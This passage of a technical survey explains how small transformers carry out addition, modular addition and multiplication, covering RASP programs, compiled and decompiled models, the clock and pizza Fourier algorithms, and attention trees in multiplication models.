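- the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The idea behind this is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. In one test, a model had to determine whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five were always 1 in training. The model could have learned to ignore those five bits, yet it got every test case right when the only 0 was among them. A one-line program that searches for a 0 anywhere gives the same answers, and ignoring the last five bits would take a longer program.

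Plain addition is hard to write in RASP-L because it requires arithmetic on positions, and models trained on it did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training. Index hints remove this need. With hints and a reversed answer, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9. To match the 7 with the 4, the program finds the first b in the line, since b is the hint before the 7, and reads the digit after it. It stores their sum, 11, at the position of the 7. After writing the a in the answer, the program looks up 8, the sum stored after the second operand's a, and adds the carry. It works out the carry from the previous column's digit sum and answer digit, as the hand-written adder does.

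Zhou and colleagues also wrote a longer program for answers in the ordinary order. It settles a carry cascade of any length by counting. For 0555 + 0446 = 1001, the column sums from left to right are 0, 9, 9 and 11. The program keeps a running count of the columns that don't sum to 9:

| Column | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Columns so far that don't sum to 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

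The units column produces a carry and has a count of 2, so its carry travels as far as the first column with a count of 1, the thousands. Each column that sums to 9 then receives a carry if the digit just written included one. The two-layer adders that Quirke and colleagues examined seem to combine three-valued carry states instead. So these trained models apparently don't follow this hand-written program, although it is correct for ordinary-order addition.

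The experiments mostly agree with the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer models from 20 random starts for each setting and tested them on 50-digit sums. With index hints, models did well on random sums whether they wrote the answer in reverse or in the ordinary order. On sums with the longest possible cascade, most models that wrote the answer in reverse were perfect once the training numbers exceeded 40 digits, while those that used the ordinary order failed. Models that wrote in reverse also learned faster. When the training data included cascades of every length equally often, models that used the ordinary order succeeded on the long cascades too. In terms of the conjecture, models trained on random sums could learn a shorter program that handles only short cascades.

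This flexibility is also a weakness. If a model fails even though a program exists, one can always blame the training data, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say in advance how varied the data must be. They also can't generally find the shortest program for a task, so in practice a task counts as simple if someone has managed to write a short program for it. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that this also depends on the choice of programming language. It gives a solution for addition that repeats a RASP-L program as many times as the problem requires. Transformers that reuse their layers in the same way generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines.

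Success on longer sums is also only indirect evidence about a model's internals. Zhou and colleagues describe their conjecture as "phenomenological" and leave open whether trained weights resemble compiled programs. They did test whether models trained to count from one number to another behaved like the expected program. Given random sequences in place of a correct count, the models almost always added 1 to the latest number, whatever came before it. The models that generalized poorly often stopped too early. Such a test can detect a model that relies on the earlier part of the count, but it can't identify which heads compute the next number.

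### Networks with a known method

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It traces how the program's variables depend on one another and lists the values each can take. It then builds an attention head for each select-aggregate pair and an MLP for each element-wise operation, and assigns them to layers. Each variable gets its own entries in the residual stream.

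Researchers know a compiled transformer's circuit in advance, so they can check interpretability methods against it. If a method proposes a circuit for a transformer compiled to sort, they can see which heads it missed and which it wrongly included. They can't do this for a transformer trained to add, because the only circuits available are those that other researchers have inferred.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trained a network on pairs of programs and their compiled weights to recover the original program from the weights. The network reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its outputs did the same job as the original program.

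Compiled weights are unlike learned ones. Sun and Toneva point out that compiled models have only hard attention, which is either fully on a token or off it, and often have more layers than they need. A method that works on compiled models may depend on these properties and so fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

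Their own experiments show that training readily departs from a program. They compressed compiled models by passing the residual stream through a smaller space. They froze the original weights and trained only the matrix that maps between the two spaces, to match the original model's output at every layer as well as its answers. One small model still worked well with 6 entries per vector instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled model stored each token's target position by setting one of many entries to 1, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number. If training changes how a quantity is stored even when the objective is to imitate the program, there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce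 the encoding a designer would choose. A trained adder could follow the designed method and still store its carries in another form.

*InterpBench* (2024) offers more realistic test cases. It contains 85 transformers trained to have the circuits of Tracr models, and one trained to have a simplified version of the proposed name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Training uses the same swaps as causal abstraction, adjusting the network until swapping the activations of a head or MLP has the same effect as swapping the matching part of the compiled model. It also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Because a person still chooses the circuit, researchers can use these models to test whether a method finds a known circuit among learned weights, but not to find out which circuit training would produce without guidance.

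### From trained weights to a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from models trained in the usual way. They first translate each model exactly into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP that has the soft attention of real transformers.

The translation works by multiplying out the network's formulas. In the first layer, a token's vector is the sum of a part for the token and a part for its position. If t and p are vectors with a single 1 that marks the token and the position, and E and P are the matrices that turn them into the network's own vectors, the score with which position i attends to position j is

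(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ QᵀK (E tⱼ + P pⱼ),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which becomes a select line with its own table. The table EᵀQᵀKE, for example, has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary and shows how strongly each token attends to each other one. People can read these tables even when they can't interpret the network's own vectors.

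The translation is exact only if the normalization layers can be replaced by linear operations. The translated program grows very quickly with depth, because every path through the network becomes a separate variable. For finding the most frequent token, a one-layer model with four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model with four heads becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

Causal pruning then removes the lines that don't matter. Huang and colleagues train a mask to select which connections to keep and replace the rest with learned constants, balancing agreement with the original model against the number of connections. They prune groups of lines first, so they never have to write out the full program. Both models that find the most frequent token were reduced to equivalent three-line programs, which count the tokens and choose the most common one.

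Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with simple primitives from a library. One table primitive selects keys equal to the query, and another selects keys one less than the query. The MLP primitives include one that passes the input on unchanged and one that sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program's predictions match the model's at every token that counted in training. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and required agreement on inputs of up to 150. Extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which some model handled the longer inputs, and failed for the other three. They also tested formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules. Extraction worked for nine of the 14 languages on which models generalized to longer strings.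 It failed for the other five because the normalization layers could not be made linear. It also failed for the three languages on which models didn't generalize.

Some of the extracted programs closely resemble ones people had already written. Zhou and colleagues' program for sorting a list picks the smallest number larger than the latest one. The extracted program attends most strongly to that number and then uses an MLP to select only that number. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the extracted program finds the earlier occurrence of the latest token and outputs the token after it, as the hand-written one does.

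### A different test of resemblance

This approach doesn't require anyone to propose the sorting method before the extraction, so finding it is stronger evidence than a match found by searching for it. RASP still influences the result, though. Any transformer that meets the normalization condition has an exact D-RASP program, so the extraction is informative only because a short program is enough.

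The library also biases the extracted programs toward its own primitives, because the method accepts a simple primitive whenever the resulting program stays close enough to the model, even if the original table was less regular. This affects how the programs read more than how many count as successes. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLPs. People had to interpret the rest from tables and sample inputs.

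The link between generalization and extraction arises partly from how extraction is tested. A model that fails on long inputs often gives erratic answers there, and a short program would have to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues examined six models that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs. They could extract programs from three of these models when the programs had to match them only on inputs up to the training length. Extraction still failed for the other three, so erratic answers don't fully explain the link.

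Circuits for a task are often not unique, but extraction can show when different circuits carry out the same method. Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random starts for each of the eight tasks. When the task was to find the most frequent token, the ten pruned circuits took seven forms, but all ten gave the same program, because a program doesn't record which head or layer performs each step. Results on other tasks were less uniform. Of the ten models trained to copy strings without repeated pairs of tokens, seven yielded programs, which were of four kinds.

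### The addition model that never learned to add

Binary addition was one of the three algorithmic tasks for which extraction failed. Huang and colleagues kept the model that did best on longer inputs among all the sizes and training settings they tried. It had four layers with two heads each and got only 50.0% of sums right at lengths up to 50, 1.1% at lengths from 51 to 100, and none at lengths from 101 to 150. Since this model had not learned to add even at the training lengths, the failed extraction gives no evidence about whether an accurate adder contains a short program.

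A one-layer adder trained with coupled positions would be a better candidate for extraction. If the labels replaced positions, the two select lines of the six-line program would match two primitives in the library, one that selects keys equal to the query and one that selects keys one lower. Extraction could then show whether the trained heads use these rules or only resemble them on average. But a match would call for some caution, because the library contains the designer's choices.

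The arithmetic after the heads would be harder to extract. Huang and colleagues try to split each MLP into a sum of functions of one input each, but this can't work for the last step of addition. A carry must increase the preferred digit by 1, or change it from 9 to 0. If the carry's effect on the scores were separate from the digit sum's, it would have to raise the score of 1 more than that of 0, the score of 2 more than that of 1, and so on up to 9, and also raise the score of 0 more than that of 9. No ten numbers can satisfy all these conditions. The MLP would have to stay whole, and the library has no primitive for adding digits, so people would have to work out the MLP's function from examples.

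The 90% threshold would also be too lenient. A program that follows the three-column method and ignores longer cascades would agree with an exact adder on almost all random five-digit sums. Researchers would have to measure agreement separately on sums with long cascades to tell the two apart.

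## Fitting formulas to the weights: modular addition

For modular addition, researchers have derived the model's method from its weights as a formula, without using a library of primitives. Few people would have chosen that formula as the starting point for a design.

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number P, the modulus. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7. In the usual set-up, each number from 0 to P − 1 is a single token, so there are no columns to align or carries to pass on. But the tokens start with random vectors, which don't encode that 5 comes after 4.

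Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all of the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

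### Numbers as angles

Modular addition can be done by spacing the numbers evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so it doesn't affect the result. Modulo 7, each step is 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the angle of 2.

The network stores each number a as the coordinates of its point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P. The frequency k is the number of steps between one number and the next. Such waves are known as Fourier features. Trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

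cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With k = 1, the points for 5 and 4 are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). Combining them with the identities gives (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

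The score peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can do this step alone. One frequency gives a blunt peak, and adding the scores from several frequencies sharpens it. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
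| Frequencies 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding a second raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers the neighbours' to 0.40. Extra frequencies are more necessary for larger moduli. Modulo 113, the neighbours score 0.998 with frequency 1 alone.

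### Testing the formula

There are 56 different frequencies modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues found that the token vectors contained only six of them to any significant degree, and that later parts of the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Cosines and sines at these five frequencies accounted for nearly all of the matrix that turns MLP activations into scores. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm, a measure of its overall size.

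The matrix therefore reads the MLP's activations along ten directions, two for each frequency. If the formula is right, the activations along each direction should be proportional to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These waves explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. At the output, a weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, waves of a single frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variance.

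To test whether the network depends on these waves, the researchers removed parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70%. That drop is small in absolute terms, because the loss was only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to begin with, but it suggests that whatever lies outside the formula is mostly noise. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

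The formula also made it possible to detect the method during training, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs showed it. After about 1,400 passes, deleting the five frequencies began to hurt the model's performance on its training pairs, so the model was already shifting from memorized answers to the formula. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after about 9,400 passes, while weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, was removing the memorized answers.

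The step that remained least clear was multiplying a wave of a by a wave of b, which the identities require. A transformer can do this in two ways. A head's attention weights can depend on one number and multiply a value that comes from the other, and the MLP's nonlinear neurons can approximate products.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called the method above the "clock" and looked at what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which adds the two numbers' vectors. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, and in both main examples the token vectors formed circles.

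Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives their midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction gives half the angle of the sum, except that it points the opposite way when the first factor is negative. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each answer owns two opposite slices of the disc. To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use absolute values, which are easy for ReLU neurons, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The pizza's score for candidate c is then

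|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2, but with frequency 1 the correct answer scores 0.90 for the first sum and only 0.22 for the second. With the clock algorithm, it scores 1 for both. The hardest pairs to add are numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. The constant-attention model was right 32.8% of the time with one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

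Two metrics distinguish the pizza algorithm from the clock algorithm. *Distance irrelevance* is the variation in the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its variation over all pairs. It should be low for a pizza, and it was 0.17 for the constant-attention model and 0.85 for the ordinary model. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a score responds in the same way to small changes in either number's vector. It should be high for a pizza, which uses only the sum of the vectors, and it was 99.37% for the constant-attention model and 33.36% for the ordinary model. On single circles of the constant-attention model, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

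When Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in different proportions, models switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the share of ordinary attention grew. Wider models needed a larger share to switch. These results cover only models whose token vectors formed clean circles, which were 34% of the accurate one-layer models and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The token vectors of some others formed lines or more complicated curves, for which no one has yet worked out a formula.

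### Writing the waves by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights for a network without attention. Each hidden neuron adds a wave of a to a wave of b and squares the result:

[cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)]².

Squaring supplies the multiplication. Its cross term, 2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂), equals

cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂).

The neuron's output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₃), and the design requires φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The phases are otherwise random. The phases cancel in the wave that depends on a + b − c, so this wave adds up across neurons. The other waves keep random phases and mostly cancel one another. This cancellation improves with more neurons, so wider networks are more accurate.

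Networks that Gromov trained from random weights came close to this design. Their weights were periodic, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero. The trained phases cancelled the unwanted waves better than random phases do. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports a similar match for sums of four numbers modulo 11, although it calls the similarity of the weights qualitative.

For the more common ReLU neurons, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, prove that weights of this kind are sufficient. With independent random phases, a neuron contributes on average

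(4/3π²) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of candidate c. The probability of a correct answer therefore tends to 1 as the network gets wider. The guarantee is very loose, because it also has to cover networks in which all neurons share one frequency. Modulo 113, its bound says nothing until the network has about nine billion neurons, while the networks that Wang and colleagues trained had 2,000.

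This average is the clock's formula, though the network has no attention. If φ₁ and φ₂ are instead equal in every neuron, the same calculation gives

(2/3π) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the pizza's. A network that adds the two numbers' vectors before the first layer has no choice, because each neuron then sees the same wave of both numbers.

### Two methods or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not separate methods. They assume that the input to each MLP neuron is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, and prove that the phases of the waves determine the geometry of the inputs. If the two phases are equal, the inputs to all neurons of one frequency lie on a flat disc formed by the pizza's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs lie on a torus,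 the surface of a doughnut, which preserves both angles. Under these assumptions, the MLP can never receive the single circle described in the clock account, on which the angles have already been added.

They then examined two models that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each supposed type. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, and both showed the disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded which pair of numbers activated a neuron most. Constant and ordinary attention gave almost the same distribution of pairs. The difference between them was 0.0237, on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.0968 between constant attention and a network with no attention layer that just adds the two vectors. Only networks that received the two vectors side by side formed a torus.

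This is strong evidence about what reaches the MLP but weaker evidence about the whole computation, partly because the phase measurements assume the neuron formula and cover only networks with one hidden layer. The disc also doesn't by itself explain why distance irrelevance differed so much between the two types of model.

Part of the disagreement arises because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a neuron's input, which is a plain sum of waves, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted its output, where the nonlinearity has already created products. But Nanda and colleagues also report products in two of the attention heads, which is harder to reconcile with the newer account.

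### A good fit to the wrong formula

The share of variance explained can't settle whether the clock or the pizza formula is the right one. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) fitted the clock formula to artificial scores generated from the pizza formula, and it explained 0.81 of the variance despite being the wrong formula. The pizza formula fitted artificial clock scores equally well.

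The clock and pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which averages about 2/π, while its square averages ½. The best-fitting clock formula therefore explains (2/π)² ÷ ½ = 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in a pure pizza model. So the clock formula's 75% on Zhong and colleagues' pizza model is not evidence that the model is partly a clock. But the 95% that Nanda and colleagues obtained is higher than a pure pizza model would allow.

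A poor fit can also mislead. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31. In ordinarily trained networks, the clock formula explained only 57% of the variance, but the fitted formula alone gave the right answer for every pair held out of training. The unexplained part correlated only weakly between runs (0.235), so it probably didn't contain a second method that the networks shared.

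Sager and colleagues therefore relied on quantities that should differ between the two accounts. Adding the pizza formula to the clock fit explained at most another 0.0012 of the variance in any trained network, compared with 0.19 for artificial pizza scores. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990. Their frequency ablations also included a control that the earlier ones lacked, which was to keep six of the 15 frequencies at random. Accuracy was 40% with those six and 86% with the six strongest.

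These networks have no attention, but they still score as clocks. The phase calculation suggests that this is because their first layer has separate weights for a and b, so the two phases can differ. High distance irrelevance is therefore not evidence that attention is multiplying anything.

In the same experiments, Sager and colleagues also varied the size of the circuit by rescaling the gradients so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally large one. This raised the effective number of neurons in use from 154 to 254 of 256. (The effective number is the count of equally strong neurons that would give the same spread of outgoing weights.) The clock formula fitted these networks less well, at 0.42, but they passed the same tests for ruling out the pizza, so the larger circuit apparently used the same method.

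### Why training arrives at waves

For modular addition, unlike column addition, several results explain much of what training finds, at least in small networks without attention.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Both numbers shared the same input weights, so φ₁ and φ₂ were equal, and the output phase was twice the input phase, as the rule φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ requires. Within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle, which cancels most of the noise from individual neurons.

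With squared activations, the cancellation is incomplete, so the combined scores have a full peak at a + b and half-sized peaks at 2a and 2b. He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator" for this reason. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, with all three frequencies equally strong, the right answer still scores highest, at 2.5. The candidates 3 and 1, which are 2 × 5 and 2 × 4 modulo 7, score 0.75 each, and the rest score −1.

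A neuron settles on one frequency because frequencies compete within it. Let u, v and s be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the output. While the weights are small and the phases match, Wang and colleagues' equations reduce to

du/dt = C v s − λu,

and likewise for v and s, where C is a constant and λ is the weight decay. Each strength helps the other two grow. If all three equal x, the growth rate is Cx² − λx, so the frequency dies out if x starts below λ/C and grows faster and faster if it starts above. A frequency with a small lead soon leaves the others behind. He and colleagues prove a similar result and compare it to a lottery, since the random starting weights determine the winner.

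Wang and colleagues use the training data to derive why the competing patterns are waves. In a table of modular addition, raising a by one shifts every answer by one, and waves are the patterns that such a shift leaves unchanged apart from a constant factor. For XOR, an operation on binary digits, the same argument predicts patterns of +1 and −1, and the networks they trained on XOR developed these patterns. The XOR result is better evidence for the theory than the explanation of waves, because the waves were already known.

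Their direct test of the competition is more limited. The simplified equations gave the same winning frequency as full training for 93% of the neurons that developed a dominant frequency. But only about half of the network's 50 neurons developed one, and there are only three possible frequencies modulo 7.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend the argument to every finite group, a class of operations that includes modular addition. They prove that when networks with squared activations are trained on the complete table in an idealized way, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation. Irreducible representations are the building blocks of a group, and for modular addition they are the frequencies.

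A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates, covers only the end result of training. It applies to two-layer networks with squared activations and at least 4(P − 1) neurons. If such a network maximizes the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score, relative to the size of its weights, then every neuron has a single frequency and matching phases, and the network as a whole uses every frequency. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five of the 56 possible frequencies. The theorem doesn't apply to transformers, but the contrast shows that accurate networks can differ in how many frequencies they use.

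### Fetching the numbers before adding them

In most of these experiments, the two numbers always appear in the same positions. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) had a small transformer find the numbers as well as add them. A problem might set c to 1, b to 17 and a to 42, then ask for b + 19 modulo 59. The model has two layers, each with one attention head, and only the second has an MLP.

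In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable in front of it, so its vector also carries that variable's name. The equals sign attends to the two operands in the question. In the second layer, the equals sign uses the names copied in the first layer to attend to the matching numbers, here the 17, along with the 19. The MLP receives the sum of the two copied vectors and adds the two numbers.

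Exoo and colleagues confirmed this division of labour by removing the attention patterns. They added the vectors that the second head would copy for two numbers and fed the sum straight to the MLP, which gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The inputs to the MLP's neurons closely matched a wave of one number plus a wave of the other. The full model also got 99.4% of sums right when training had excluded that pair of numbers in every form, and 99.6% when a variable appeared in a position it had never occupied in training. The analysis of the internals covers a single training run.

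The split resembles the one in the hand-written column adder, but this MLP adds angles, while the hand-written MLP uses flat-topped bumps. Because this MLP receives a plain sum of two vectors, its scores should also depend on a − b, as they do in the pizza algorithm.

### A design that came after the network

The match between trained and hand-written weights is easier to verify here than for column addition, because Gromov could check an equation between phases, neuron by neuron, instead of comparing attention patterns by eye. But the hand-written weights followed a discovery about trained networks, much as Quirke and colleagues' three-valued algorithm did. Gromov's paper cites an earlier blog post that describes reverse-engineering a transformer trained on this task. The match therefore shows that people understood the solution well enough to rebuild it, but not whether training tends to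 find what people would have designed.

A person's first design would probably add a and b, then subtract P if the total was P or more. A network that adds angles doesn't need to check whether the total reached P. Researchers who looked only for that check might have found it with a probe and missed the method the network was using. Once they had the formula, researchers knew to look for waves in other models. They have since reported them in the digit representations of models trained to multiply and, as helices, in the number representations of general language models.

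## Multiplication: partial products, carries and the effect of training format

Multiplication has columns and carries, which modular addition lacks. Both are harder to handle than in ordinary addition because one column can contain several digit products, and its carry can be much larger than 1.

### Long multiplication by columns

The column method, which the hand-written multiplier also uses, is easier to compare with a network than the usual row-by-row method. Number the operands' digits from the units up, as a₀, a₁ and so on for one operand and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. The product aᵢbⱼ belongs to column i + j, so the sum for column k is

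Sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.

If γₖ is the carry into the column, its answer digit and outgoing carry are

dₖ = (Sₖ + γₖ) mod 10 and γₖ₊₁ = ⌊(Sₖ + γₖ)/10⌋.

The quantity Sₖ + γₖ is the column's running total. For 12 × 34 = 408, the columns work out as follows:

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Running total | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
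| Tens | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

When both operands have four digits, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products, and the eighth answer digit is just a carry. The thousands column, in the middle, uses all eight operand digits. Carries can make the leading digit depend on all eight too. For example, 3162 × 3162 is 09998244 and 3162 × 3163 is 10001406, so changing a units digit changes the first digit of the answer. Such cases are rare because the operands' leading digits nearly always determine the answer's leading digit, but no operand digit can safely be ignored in the middle columns.

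Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, saw the effect in a one-layer model that multiplied five-digit numbers and wrote its answers in reverse. The model got the units digit right every time and the leading digit right 99.5% of the time. Its accuracy on the six middle digits was between 9.5% and 13.4%, about the same as guessing.

Large carries also break the hand-written adder's method of working out a carry from the finished column and its answer digit. In both 94 × 94 = 8836 and 99 × 99 = 9801, the hundreds column sums to 81 before carries and the hundreds digit is 8, but the carry out of that column is 8 in the first case and 9 in the second. The hand-written multiplier for two-digit operands avoids this problem by first splitting the column sums into digits, which keeps its carries at 2 or less.

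A transformer can in principle be built to multiply numbers of any given length. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, prove that a fixed number of layers can multiply n-digit numbers if the dimension of the network's vectors can grow in proportion to n² and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. If the precision stays fixed, no network of fixed depth and polynomial size can multiply numbers of every length.

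### Multiplying by a single digit

The adder's carry test still works when one operand has a single digit, because no carry can then exceed 8. In 47 × 6 = 282, the tens column has a product of 24 and an answer digit of 8, so the incoming carry must be 4. The total is then 28, and the outgoing carry is 2.

Trained models seem to have the parts for such a test. In the reversed one-layer, three-head model that Qiu and colleagues examined in 2024, one head attends to the digit to be multiplied, another to the previous column, and the third mainly to answer digits already written. In their 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues tested the heads of a model of this kind by replacing each head's output with its average. They measured the loss on problems chosen for each subtask:

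| Ablated head | Digit products | Carries | Carries passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |

Each subtask depends mostly on one head. Qiu and colleagues describe the other effects as minor, but a loss of 1 means the model typically gives the right digit a probability of only about 37%, so the subtasks are not cleanly divided among the heads. The ablations also don't show whether the third head supports the adder's carry test or some other rule that uses the written digits.

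### Removing the written working during training

Multiplying two longer numbers is much harder to learn from answers alone. One remedy is to train the model with the written working, or chain of thought, and then gradually remove it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) illustrates this with 12 × 34. The model first learns to write the two rows, 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30), with their digits reversed, before the answer. Each later stage removes a little more of the working, and by the sixth stage the model has to write 408 immediately.

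In 2025, other researchers used this recipe to train a small model from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, then examined how it worked. The model had two layers with four heads each. After every pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the working. After 13 passes, the model solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any working.

An identical model trained only on problems and answers solved about 1% of problems, even after 60 passes through the training data. It predicted about 81% of individual digits correctly, having learned the two lowest digits and the highest but not the middle ones. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

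### An attention tree for the third answer digit

The researchers use the example 8331 × 5015 = 41779965. To find the hundreds digit, the successful model needs three products from the hundreds column, 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18. It also needs the carry from the tens column, which depends on three more products. The tens column has 3 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 16 and the units column has 1 × 5 = 5, so the carry is 1. The total is therefore 18 + 1 = 19, and the hundreds digit is 9.

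At the position where the model predicts this digit, four heads that each fetched one pair of operand digits would cover only four of the six pairs. The model gets around this limit by storing pairs at earlier tokens, where first-layer heads attend to one digit from each operand and write a mixture of the two into the token's vector. When the model predicts the answer digit, second-layer heads retrieve the required pairs by attending to the tokens that hold them. The researchers call this pattern an attention tree, with the answer digit at the root, the storage tokens as branches and the operand digits as leaves. The model can store a pair only at a token that comes after both of its digits.

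The tree gathers the digit pairs needed for one answer digit, which is closer to the column method than to the working the model saw in training. That working went row by row, multiplying 8331 by each digit of 5015 in turn and keeping a running total of the rows. So when the working was removed, the model seems to have learned a different method rather than carrying out the same steps without writing them down.

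### Digits on a prism

An attention head that attends to two digits adds their vectors, weighted by attention, rather than multiplying the digits. Each digit has ten possible vectors, so the head has a hundred possible outputs, which form a copy of one digit's ten points around each of the other's. This pattern is called a Minkowski sum, and the researchers found such patterns in the outputs of the model's heads.

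The shape matters because the sum must still reveal which digits went into it. If the vectors lay evenly spaced along a line, a head with equal weights would produce the same output for 2 and 6 as for 3 and 5, although the products are 12 and 15. That would suffice for addition, where the hand-written heads copy digit values, but not for multiplication. (Swapping the two digits does no harm, because 2 × 6 and 6 × 2 are equal.)

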